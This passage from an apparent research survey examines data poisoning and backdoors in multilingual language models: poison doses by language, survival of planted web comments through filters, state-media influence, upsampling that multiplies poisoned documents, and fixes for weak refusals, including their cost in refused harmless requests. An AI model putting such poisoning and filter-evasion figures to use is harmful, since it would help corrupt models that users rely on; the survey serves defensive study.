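| He and colleagues | One or two of 12 languages | 1,000 per language in the main tests | 5,000 for every language |
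| Beniwal and colleagues | One of six languages | 600, 800 or 1,000 | 4,000 for every language |
| Li and colleagues | English or Chinese | 200 | 2,000 for every language |
| Wang and colleagues | Malay–Javanese | 1,024 in the main test | 430,000 pairs |

The first three studies gave every language the same amount of fine-tuning data. The translation study used language pairs of very different sizes, but it did not test whether the same attack needed more poison in a large pair. Tamil–Javanese had only 70,000 sentence pairs and a higher attack success rate than Malay–Javanese, which fits the claim, but the trigger words and script also differed.

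The toxicity experiments do allow one comparison of cost. They used the same number of poisoned sentences in each language, so if Hindi were cheaper to poison, the backdoor should have worked better in Hindi than in the European languages. These are the success rates, in percent, in the poisoned language itself for the meaningless string:

| Model | Hindi, 600 | European average, 600 | Hindi, 800 | European average, 800 | Hindi, 1,000 | European average, 1,000 |
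| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 87.4 | 70.6 | 86.6 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 26.0 | 63.8 | 54.0 | 98.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 86.8 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 99.7 | 91.2 | 88.8 |

The backdoor worked more often in Hindi than the European average in six of the nine comparisons and less often in three. In Llama, Hindi was 19 points below that average at the smallest dose, where an advantage for the attacker would matter most. The European languages also differed greatly from one another. In Aya, the backdoor worked in about 95% of German tests but only about half of English ones.

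Hindi therefore does not consistently require less poison, but this is not strong evidence against the local rule, which says that the amount of poison needed is proportional to the amount of clean data on the target. The languages had different amounts of pretraining text but equal amounts of clean fine-tuning data, and the poison was added during fine-tuning. If clean data competes mainly with poison from the same stage of training, as the experiments on image generators suggest, the languages should require about equal amounts of poison.

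Beniwal and colleagues tested thirteen trigger words that differed in how often they appear in clean data. The backdoor's average success rate was 19.3% for rare words and 16.6% for common ones, which appeared roughly ten times as often or more. The difference is small, but these averages include many tests in other languages where the backdoor did not work at all.

Wang and colleagues compared Indonesian words that Malay also uses with words that it does not, at a fixed dose of 4,096 poisoned pairs. They suggest that the shared words were harder to attack because more clean text contained them. Their results, in percent, only partly agree:

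| Trigger words | Indonesian to English | Indonesian to Javanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nouns shared with Malay | 19.3 | 58.2 |
| Nouns not used in Malay | 32.0 | 39.9 |
| Adjectives shared with Malay | 10.7 | 51.2 |
| Adjectives not used in Malay | 19.0 | 55.5 |

The shared words were harder to attack in three of the four comparisons, but in translation into Javanese, shared nouns were considerably easier to attack. Each row averages only ten words, and the researchers did not count how often each word appeared.

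Plant, Giuffrida and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Vulnerability to Poisoning Attacks in Low-Resource Settings*, manipulated the data used to train BERT, an older language model, for particular tasks. Its performance fell by more than 30% on average when over half of the examples were poisoned. They also found that Basque models were vulnerable to the same kind of attack, so a smaller language offers no immunity to very high doses of poison. But almost any model would suffer if most of its training examples were wrong, and the study does not establish that it takes less poison to harm a Basque model than one for a larger language.

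The dialect experiment had a similar gap, since it included no matching poison in standard English. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoning in Hindi, describes such attacks in low-resource languages as relatively underexplored.

A low-resource language could still be easier to attack if more of the planted text survives filtering. In the translation study, filters that discarded the worst-scoring fifth of the Malay–Javanese data kept between 76% and nearly 100% of the poison made from Malay and Javanese sentences. One filter, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, even gave some sentences a better score after the researchers inserted random words, though only in low-resource language pairs.

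*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that attackers may also find it easier to fill a large share of the web text in a smaller language. That would make an attack easier only if the amount of poison needed depends on the share of text that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents.

### No joint test of refusals and poison

No published experiment appears to have measured both refusals and the poison dose in the same languages on the same models, so the closest substitute is to compare separate studies. Ifebi and colleagues tested refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, the same two models used in the toxicity experiments, and both studies included Hindi.

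Llama refused much less often in the tier that includes Hindi than in the tier above. If languages with weaker refusals took less poison, Hindi should have been easy to poison in Llama. It was harder to poison than every other language except English with 600 poisoned sentences, but easier than all of them except Portuguese with 1,000.

This comparison is loose, because one study measured answers to harmful requests and the other measured wrong toxicity labels. The refusal result also combines four languages. A direct test could measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi and Yoruba, then find the smallest dose of poison that produces the same behaviour in each language.

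## Who writes the text in thinly covered languages

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how much poison to add. On the open web, a source's share of the text also depends on how much everyone else writes. A publisher with 5,000 pages would supply about 0.1% of the text in a language with 5 million other pages, but half of it in a language with only 5,000 other pages. The publisher should therefore have far more influence over a model's ordinary answers in the second language, though its share of the text should matter much less for a backdoor with an invented trigger.

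### Languages with very few sources

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, sorted nearly 100 snapshots of Common Crawl by language to build a training corpus for languages other than English. They counted each combination of language and script separately, which gave 1,868 combinations:

| Documents in the corpus | Combinations of language and script | Share of all combinations |
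| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10,000 | 203 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 but fewer than 10,000 | 271 | 15% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 752 | 40% |
| 100 or fewer | 642 | 34% |

In 1,320 of the combinations, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. This is partly because some languages have little else online. The language identification software had also often learned the rarest languages from Bible translations, so it may recognise scripture more easily than a forum post.

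The languages in most safety studies have much more text than this. The corpus has about 1.2 million documents in Swahili, 1.6 million in Khmer and 430,000 in Amharic. A thousand planted pages would make up about 0.2% of the Amharic documents and less than 0.1% of the Swahili ones, although they could still outnumber the true pages on a narrow subject. In a language with 100 documents, a thousand planted pages would outnumber the rest ten to one, but a model would probably know too little of the language to give useful answers.

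### State media in Chinese

The best-documented case of one source influencing language models comes from Chinese, which is not a rare language. Mandarin has 636 million documents in FineWeb2, second only to Russian. The case is therefore evidence about the effect of a source's share of the text, not the effect of rarity.

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies. For the first, they collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages that overlapped with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number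 from Chinese Wikipedia.

The share was much higher on the subjects the state controls most closely. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall average. A source can therefore supply much of the training text on one subject even if it supplies little of the language's text overall.

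Most of the matches were partial, often just a shared passage, and some of the overlap was standard official wording. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the text.

In the second study, researchers looked for signs of the same text in commercial models by giving them the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This suggests the companies trained their models on such text.

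### What 6,400 articles changed

The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period, or general Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers about Chinese politics with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

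After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy.

General web text also made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the strongest effect, stronger even than other state-controlled news on similar topics. The shift was largest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some characters or tokens with Chinese.

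The figure of 6,400 articles is not a poison dose of the kind discussed earlier. It was the first point at which the researchers tested the model, so fewer articles might have been enough. But the model was trained on the articles late in its training, with no other text mixed in. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents and would probably have less effect.

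The next two studies again tested commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after the answers had been translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%. Automated judging showed the same tendency in three other models. It was stronger in the larger ones, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Real users' questions produced similar results.

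These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese writing about China. Many Chinese speakers may hold favourable views without state direction, and censorship removes some unfavourable writing. The evidence that scripted text has an effect of its own comes mainly from the Llama experiment.

### Low press freedom and favourable answers

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both its national language and English. Where press freedom was low, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than the English ones. In the countries with the most press freedom, they were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

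The pattern generally disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so the languages of countries with little press freedom don't produce more favourable answers about every country. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the comparison with newer models across 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including how people write about their government when nobody is directing them. But a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main explanation. Vietnamese and Turkish both have more documents than Swedish in FineWeb2, even though Vietnam and Türkiye are in the lowest category for press freedom and Sweden is in the highest.

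Waight and colleagues expect a source to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same wording, and writes in an underrepresented language spoken mainly in one country. This hypothesis is the part of their argument closest to the claim about thin regions, but they did not test whether influence grows as a language's share of the training data shrinks.

They did test the effect of a language being concentrated in one country, using childhood vaccination schedules. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive each dose. The most informative cases were doses for which a country's schedule differed from the American one. GPT-4o gave the official age an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% if it had 98%.

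The models gave the American age far more often, in 51% to 69% of these cases, which gave parents the wrong country's schedule. American health advice seems to outweigh what a national health ministry publishes, even when the question is in that country's language. The same dominance might, however, protect a small language from false claims by a local source.

### Machine-translated Wikipedias

One source can also come to dominate the text in a language by accident. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and many of the smaller ones contain large amounts of unedited machine translation. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in them were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025). The magazine also audited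 the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences included machine-translated passages.

In the extreme case of the Greenlandic edition, people who did not speak the language had written virtually every article, and Wikipedia has since closed the edition. Other small editions have few people to correct mistakes. The Zulu edition had 12,732 articles but only 120 active registered users in September 2026, although Zulu has millions of speakers.

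The effect on language models depends on how much of their training text comes from Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review reports that Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text for languages with few speakers. It makes up only a small fraction of FineWeb2's text in most languages, but developers may add more Wikipedia text separately. The training data for Apertus, an open multilingual model, included a Wikipedia collection as well as the web text from FineWeb2, according to *Apertus* (2025).

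Bad translation differs from deliberate poisoning because its errors are spread over every subject and serve nobody's purpose, whereas an attacker chooses a false answer or a hidden behaviour and repeats it. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) describes articles with whole sections mistranslated or left untranslated. A model trained on such text would probably write the language badly, but there is no reason to expect it to favour a company or respond to a trigger.

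The two problems may still overlap. Translation software tends to make the same mistake every time, so a mistranslated medical term could appear in hundreds of articles and have much the same effect as a repeated falsehood. If no fluent speaker reads an edition, a deliberate falsehood could stay there for a long time.

### How much planted text survives

The earlier estimate that 0.13% of attempts to plant text in website comments succeed comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026. The researchers sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and measured how many passed each stage of an open data-preparation process, Dolma 3:

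| Stage | Share that passed |
| --- | --- |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules on matters such as length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five stages | 0.13% |

The researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with their own short texts, then ran the copies through the process. They posted nothing on real websites. The estimate assumes that every site with a comment section would accept a planted comment, so it may be too high for sites that block automated posting. Other developers collect and filter data differently, which could raise or lower the figure.

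The estimate is hard to combine with the finding that 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, 250 surviving comments would be too few.

Text that reaches the corpus may also have little effect on the finished assistant. One experiment used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on data that included short texts favouring one company over its rival. When these texts made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured that company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. After both models were fine-tuned on clean data, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. At the highest share of biased texts tested, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect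 after fine-tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%.

### Whether filters are weaker in small languages

The 0.13% figure can't be applied to a small language, because one of the filters discards pages that aren't in English. The study also suggests that attackers could more easily saturate the text in such languages, but this is untested. The evidence on how developers filter text in those languages is better.

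Some filters are clearly weaker. *Apertus* removed low-quality and toxic text only in the 20 languages with the most data. For the rest, it used FineWeb2 unchanged because there was too little text to spare. As a rough illustration, leaving out the quality filter would raise the estimate for comments from 0.13% to 0.28% if everything else stayed the same.

FineWeb2 had already been filtered, however, and some of its filters are strict in small languages. When Penedo and colleagues tested different settings on Swahili, the best one removed almost 65% of the documents because the software gave them too low a confidence score for Swahili. They also added a filter for small languages, because sometimes more than 90% of the text that the software labelled as a small language was in a larger related one.

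These filters check whether a text is in the right language and looks like normal writing, but not whether it is true. A fluent falsehood could therefore pass them more easily than an accurate but badly spelled forum post.

Poor Wikipedia editions can also weaken the filters. Penedo and colleagues used each language's Wikipedia to set some of their thresholds and to help find that language's most common words, which a document must contain to pass. Some editions contained so much English that English words dominated the lists until the team corrected for it. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* points out a similar circularity in language identification, because most software that covers all of Wikipedia's languages was trained on Wikipedia.

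People who know a language can build better training collections for it. Penedo and colleagues found that, in some of the languages they tested, models trained on a collection designed for that language alone outperformed models trained on FineWeb2. But they consider it impractical to design filters by hand for more than a thousand languages, and they had people audit the special filter in only three of the smaller ones. A developer can defend against planted comments without reading the language. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes removing comment sections before extracting a page's text, which would work equally well in English and Amharic.

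## Rebalancing the data and repairing the gaps

Developers of multilingual models usually upsample small languages, which means showing the model text in those languages more often than its share of the collected data. Without upsampling, the model would see so little of a small language that it would hardly learn it. Upsampling should improve the model's grasp of the language, but it also repeats anything an attacker has planted in the text.

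### How upsampling works

The standard method raises the size of each language's text to a power a between 0 and 1. If language i has nᵢ documents, its share of what the model reads is

share of language i = nᵢ^a / (n₁^a + n₂^a + … + nₖ^a)

where k is the number of languages. When a is 1, every language keeps its natural share, and when a is 0, all languages get equal shares. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, list the settings of several earlier models, which range from about 0.7 for mBERT to 0.3 for XLM-R and mT5. The collection behind mT5 had 70 times as much English as Chinese, but at 0.3 the model read only 3.4 times as much.

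Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents in English and 1,000 in a small language, and training lasts for 1,001,000 readings, enough for one pass over everything. With an a of 0.3, the shares are:

- English: 63.1 / (63.1 + 7.9) = 88.8%
- Small language: 7.9 / (63.1 + 7.9) = 11.2%

The small language naturally makes up 0.1% of the data, or 1,000 documents. Rebalancing gives it about 112,000 readings, so training uses each document about 112 times. These extra readings replace English ones, so training leaves out about one English document in nine.

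### Ten poisoned documents, read 112 times each

If an attacker wrote ten of the 1,000 documents, upsampling repeats those ten as well. The following figures come from the formula, not from an experiment:

| Power a | Small language's share of readings | Readings of each document | Readings of the ten poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 307 |
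| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 1,119 |
| 0 | 50% | 501 | 5,005 |

Upsampling repeats clean and poisoned documents equally, so the poison makes up 1% of the small language's text in every row. Upsampling therefore makes no difference under the local rule, in which poison competes only with clean text on the same target. It makes a large difference under the percentage rule, because an a of 0.3 raises the poison's share of all the training text from 0.001% to 0.11%.

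The outcome under the constant rule is unclear because it depends on whether a repeated document counts once or every time it is read. Ten documents are far fewer than 250, but 1,119 readings are far more. If every reading counts, upsampling makes the small language easier to attack than English, because an attacker could get 250 readings from 3 documents in the small language but would need about 280 documents in English.

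A repeated document probably teaches a model less than a new one. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and used this formula for the value of repeated text:

effective amount = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(r − 1))) / λ]

Here U is the amount of unique text, r is the number of times the model reads it, and λ is how quickly repeats lose their value. With an invented λ of 0.1, 112 readings of a document count as about 11 new documents. The ten poisoned documents would then count as about 110, which is again below 250.

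That discount may not apply to poison, because Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula to how well models predict ordinary text. Chung and colleagues warn that heavy repetition makes a model more likely to memorise private or sensitive passages, and repetition could also make it more likely to memorise a planted passage. Researchers could test this by training several models on the same poisoned corpus and changing only the value of a.

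### What balancing costs

Chung and colleagues compared models of three sizes on English and Yoruba, the languages with the most and the least text in their collection. With too little upsampling, the models predicted unseen Yoruba text much worse than English, and a larger model hardly narrowed the gap. Too much upsampling made them begin to overfit, learning the particular Yoruba documents repeated in training and getting worse at predicting new ones. The largest model overfitted badly, while the smallest showed obvious signs of overfitting only in a longer training run.

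Overfitting on one language may harm the others too. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times could do as much damage as halving the model's size. The small language in the example above is in almost exactly this situation.

UniMax caps the number of passes over any language and divides the remaining readings equally among the languages with enough text. It did better than the standard method on a multilingual question-answering test and showed no sign of overfitting. A cap would also limit how often poisoned documents are repeated. With a maximum of five passes, the ten poisoned documents would get 50 readings in total instead of 1,119, although the small language's share would fall to 0.5%.

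Upsampling also repeats labelling errors. Chung and colleagues describe an extreme case in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in a popular collection were well-formed Marathi. 50% were in other languages and 10% were not language at all, so upsampling the documents labelled as Marathi would mostly repeat text that isn't Marathi.

Even without repetition, adding languages strains a model's limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages, without worse performance on the original ones, requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total text. That takes about 3.8 times as much computing (1.4 × 2.74). Each language needs 32% less text than before, because training on one language also improves performance on others.

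How much a second language helps depends on the pair. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on an even mix of two languages with models trained on one. If the second language had no effect, the mixed model would need twice as much text in total to reach the same skill in the first. On average it needed more than that, so the languages interfered with each other. On a scale where zero means no effect and negative numbers mean interference, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39.

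English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. But English lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, because it gained less from other languages than they gained from it. A developer whose customers mostly write in English therefore has a reason to keep other languages' shares of the training data small.

None of these measurements show whether a model that understands Yoruba better also refuses more often in Yoruba. If mismatched generalization causes the refusal gap, extra pretraining text could make the model more dangerous at first, because it could then answer harmful requests that it used to garble.

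### Dialects that filters remove

Sampling by language does not help a dialect that software labels as English. In the example above, the model trains on each English document only 0.89 times on average, so it would also train less on text in African American English.

A developer could label the dialect separately and upsample it, but filters may already have removed much of the text. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that quality filters and automated toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English. They also cite evidence that differences in grammar and word choice can change whether a classifier treats a text as hateful or harmful. A toxicity filter can therefore discard a harmless post because of how its author writes.

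Repeating the documents that survive a filter can't replace the variety lost with the rest. If a filter keeps 100 of 1,000 dialect documents, training on each of them ten times restores the original amount of training data but covers only a tenth of the content. The surviving documents may also be the ones most like standard English. Loosening the filter would bring back more of the real dialect, but it could also let in more planted text. Planted text would make up a larger share of the dialect data only if the filter had been removing it at a higher rate than genuine text.

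Fine-tuning can repair some dialect problems later. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method for Singlish that reduced toxic output by 99%, though toxic output is a different problem from answering harmful requests.

### Adding refusals in other languages

The most direct way to repair the refusal gap is to translate English safety examples. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the MultiJail benchmark, proposes this method. It uses a model to translate unsafe requests with safe answers into other languages, and mixes in ordinary questions so that the trained model does not overfit to safety examples.

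A larger test of translated examples had disappointing results. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained Llama-2-7B on balanced amounts of translated safety data in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. In one version the model imitated good answers, and in another a reward model then guided further training. The table compares both with the untrained model and with Meta's own chat version. The harmful percentages leave out irrelevant replies:

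| Training | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant replies, high-resource | Relevant replies, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Imitation | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Imitation, then reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Imitation training reduced harmful answers by 20 points in high-resource languages but by only 10 in low-resource ones. Training with the reward model undid much of that progress in both groups. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

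Even the 10-point improvement may do little to hinder an attacker. Multiplying the harmful percentage by the percentage of relevant replies gives a rough rate of harmful answers among all replies. In the low-resource languages, that rate was about 20% both before imitation training (0.804 × 0.248) and after it (0.706 × 0.282). The rate barely changed because the model understood more requests after training, which offset its refusing a larger share of those it understood.

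Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably starts in pretraining, with too little text in these languages, but their direct test of this is weak. They gave the same imitation training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Its percentage of harmful responses was 2.4 points lower than Llama's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups did not shrink. Poor translations of the training examples could also explain why the low-resource languages improved less.

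### Copying the strength of the English preference

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to get around bad translations by using the model's own behaviour in English as the standard. They measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = log P(safe answer) / its length − log P(unsafe answer) / its length

P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, and dividing by length stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili.

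MPO adjusts the model until the gap for each translated example approaches the gap for its English original. A second part of the training keeps the model's English activations close to what they were. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 examples, each in English and six other languages. These are the attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent:

| Model | Average of six languages, before | After | Bengali, before | After | Swahili, before | After |
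| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 6.0 | 49.5 | 12.4 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.0 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 30.3 | 73.0 | 53.7 | 98.1 | 92.4 |

Llama's results show that fine-tuning can greatly improve safety in a low-resource language. DPO, a common method that learns directly from the translated pairs, reduced Llama's average to 14.7% with the same data, but the Swahili rate stayed at 37.1%. The English standard also seems to matter, since Llama's average rose to 58.2% when Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead.

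These rates overstate the danger because they count every irrelevant reply as a successful attack. Qwen scored 2.4 out of 10 for following instructions in Swahili and often gave unrelated replies, so its 98.1% attack success rate probably reflects poor Swahili more than harmful advice. Some of Llama's improvement could also come from replacing useless replies with clear refusals.

The Qwen results also support a weaker version of Shen and colleagues' conclusion. Safety training can do little in a language the model can barely use, but a few good examples may be enough if the model is reasonably competent in it.

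### Using what the model knows in English

Another approach relies on English requests. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, first tested whether the language of the request or the language of the answer causes more of the failures. These are the attack success rates for low-resource languages, in percent:

| Request | Answer | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
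| Low-resource language | Low-resource language | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| English | Low-resource language | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| Low-resource language | English | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The language of the answer mattered much more. A model that had to answer in English usually refused, even when the request was in Javanese or Swahili. This agrees with the evidence from activations that models often detect harmful requests in other languages but fail to refuse them. The test counted only requests that the model answered in the required language in all three conditions, so it probably leaves out the cases where the model was least proficient in the language.

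Zhang, Guo and colleagues therefore trained models on harmful requests written in English. Each request included an instruction to answer in another language and was paired with a standard refusal in that language. Because the requests don't need translating, they contain no translation errors. The trained models blocked more than 99% of the requests in MultiJail, including those in languages that never appeared in the training requests. Training on English requests also changed the models' weights less than training on translated ones, which should help preserve the models' other abilities.

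Copying refusals from a different model is riskier. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous and confused the smaller models. Filtering out the ambiguous refusals reduced the damage.

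Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Zhao and colleagues found that extra examples brought diminishing gains, and that too many made some of the competing methods worse. This is encouraging for languages with few fluent reviewers, because checking a small set well may be worth more than translating a large one.

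### The cost in refused harmless requests

Standard tests of general ability don't reliably show whether a repair makes a model refuse too many harmless requests. After MPO, Llama's average score on a multilingual exam fell only from 48.5% to 47.9%, and its score for following instructions rose slightly. The models trained with English requests kept 95% of their average performance on similar exams. But exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model could do well on them and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

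Aziz and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests directly. Their repair leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's activations to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. The method adds the harmfulness direction for harmful prompts, to push the model towards refusing, and removes it for harmless ones. The classifier learns mostly from high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to correct for that language's lower harmfulness scores.

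The first row of this table averages three models and six low-resource languages, and the others show how much the results varied. All the figures are percentages of requests refused:

| Model and language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 43.9 | 67.2 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma, Yoruba | 66.6 | 90.4 | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5 | 87.2 | 39.8 | 48.6 |
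| Qwen, Sinhala | 41.4 | 74.7 | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6 | 53.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8 | 32.3 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

On average, the repair raised the refusal rate by 23 percentage points for harmful requests and 3 points for harmless ones. In Yoruba, Gemma refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests more than doubled, to about one in four. After the repair, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was still about 20 points below the 87.9% that the models reached in high-resource languages without any repair.

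The repair improved Llama only when it included the few examples in the target language. With them, the difference between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 26.6 to 41.5 points, but without them it fell to 19.0. Qwen and Gemma improved with or without the examples.

A competing method, AdaSteer, shows why both rates matter. With the same data, it made Llama refuse 83.4% of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with the 53.7% in the table, but also 79.2% of harmless ones.

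A 3-point rise in wrongly refused harmless requests may be a bigger problem than it sounds, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests in a language are harmful. The average repair would then stop about 23 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 2,900 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern weapons, but probably not if they mostly concern insults. The repair also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model.

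Small repair sets have an advantage against poisoning because a fluent speaker could read every example before the developer uses it. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, even in a dataset of 100,000 examples, and nobody is likely to check a dataset that large by hand. By comparison, Aziz and colleagues used 64 examples for a language, and MPO used 100.
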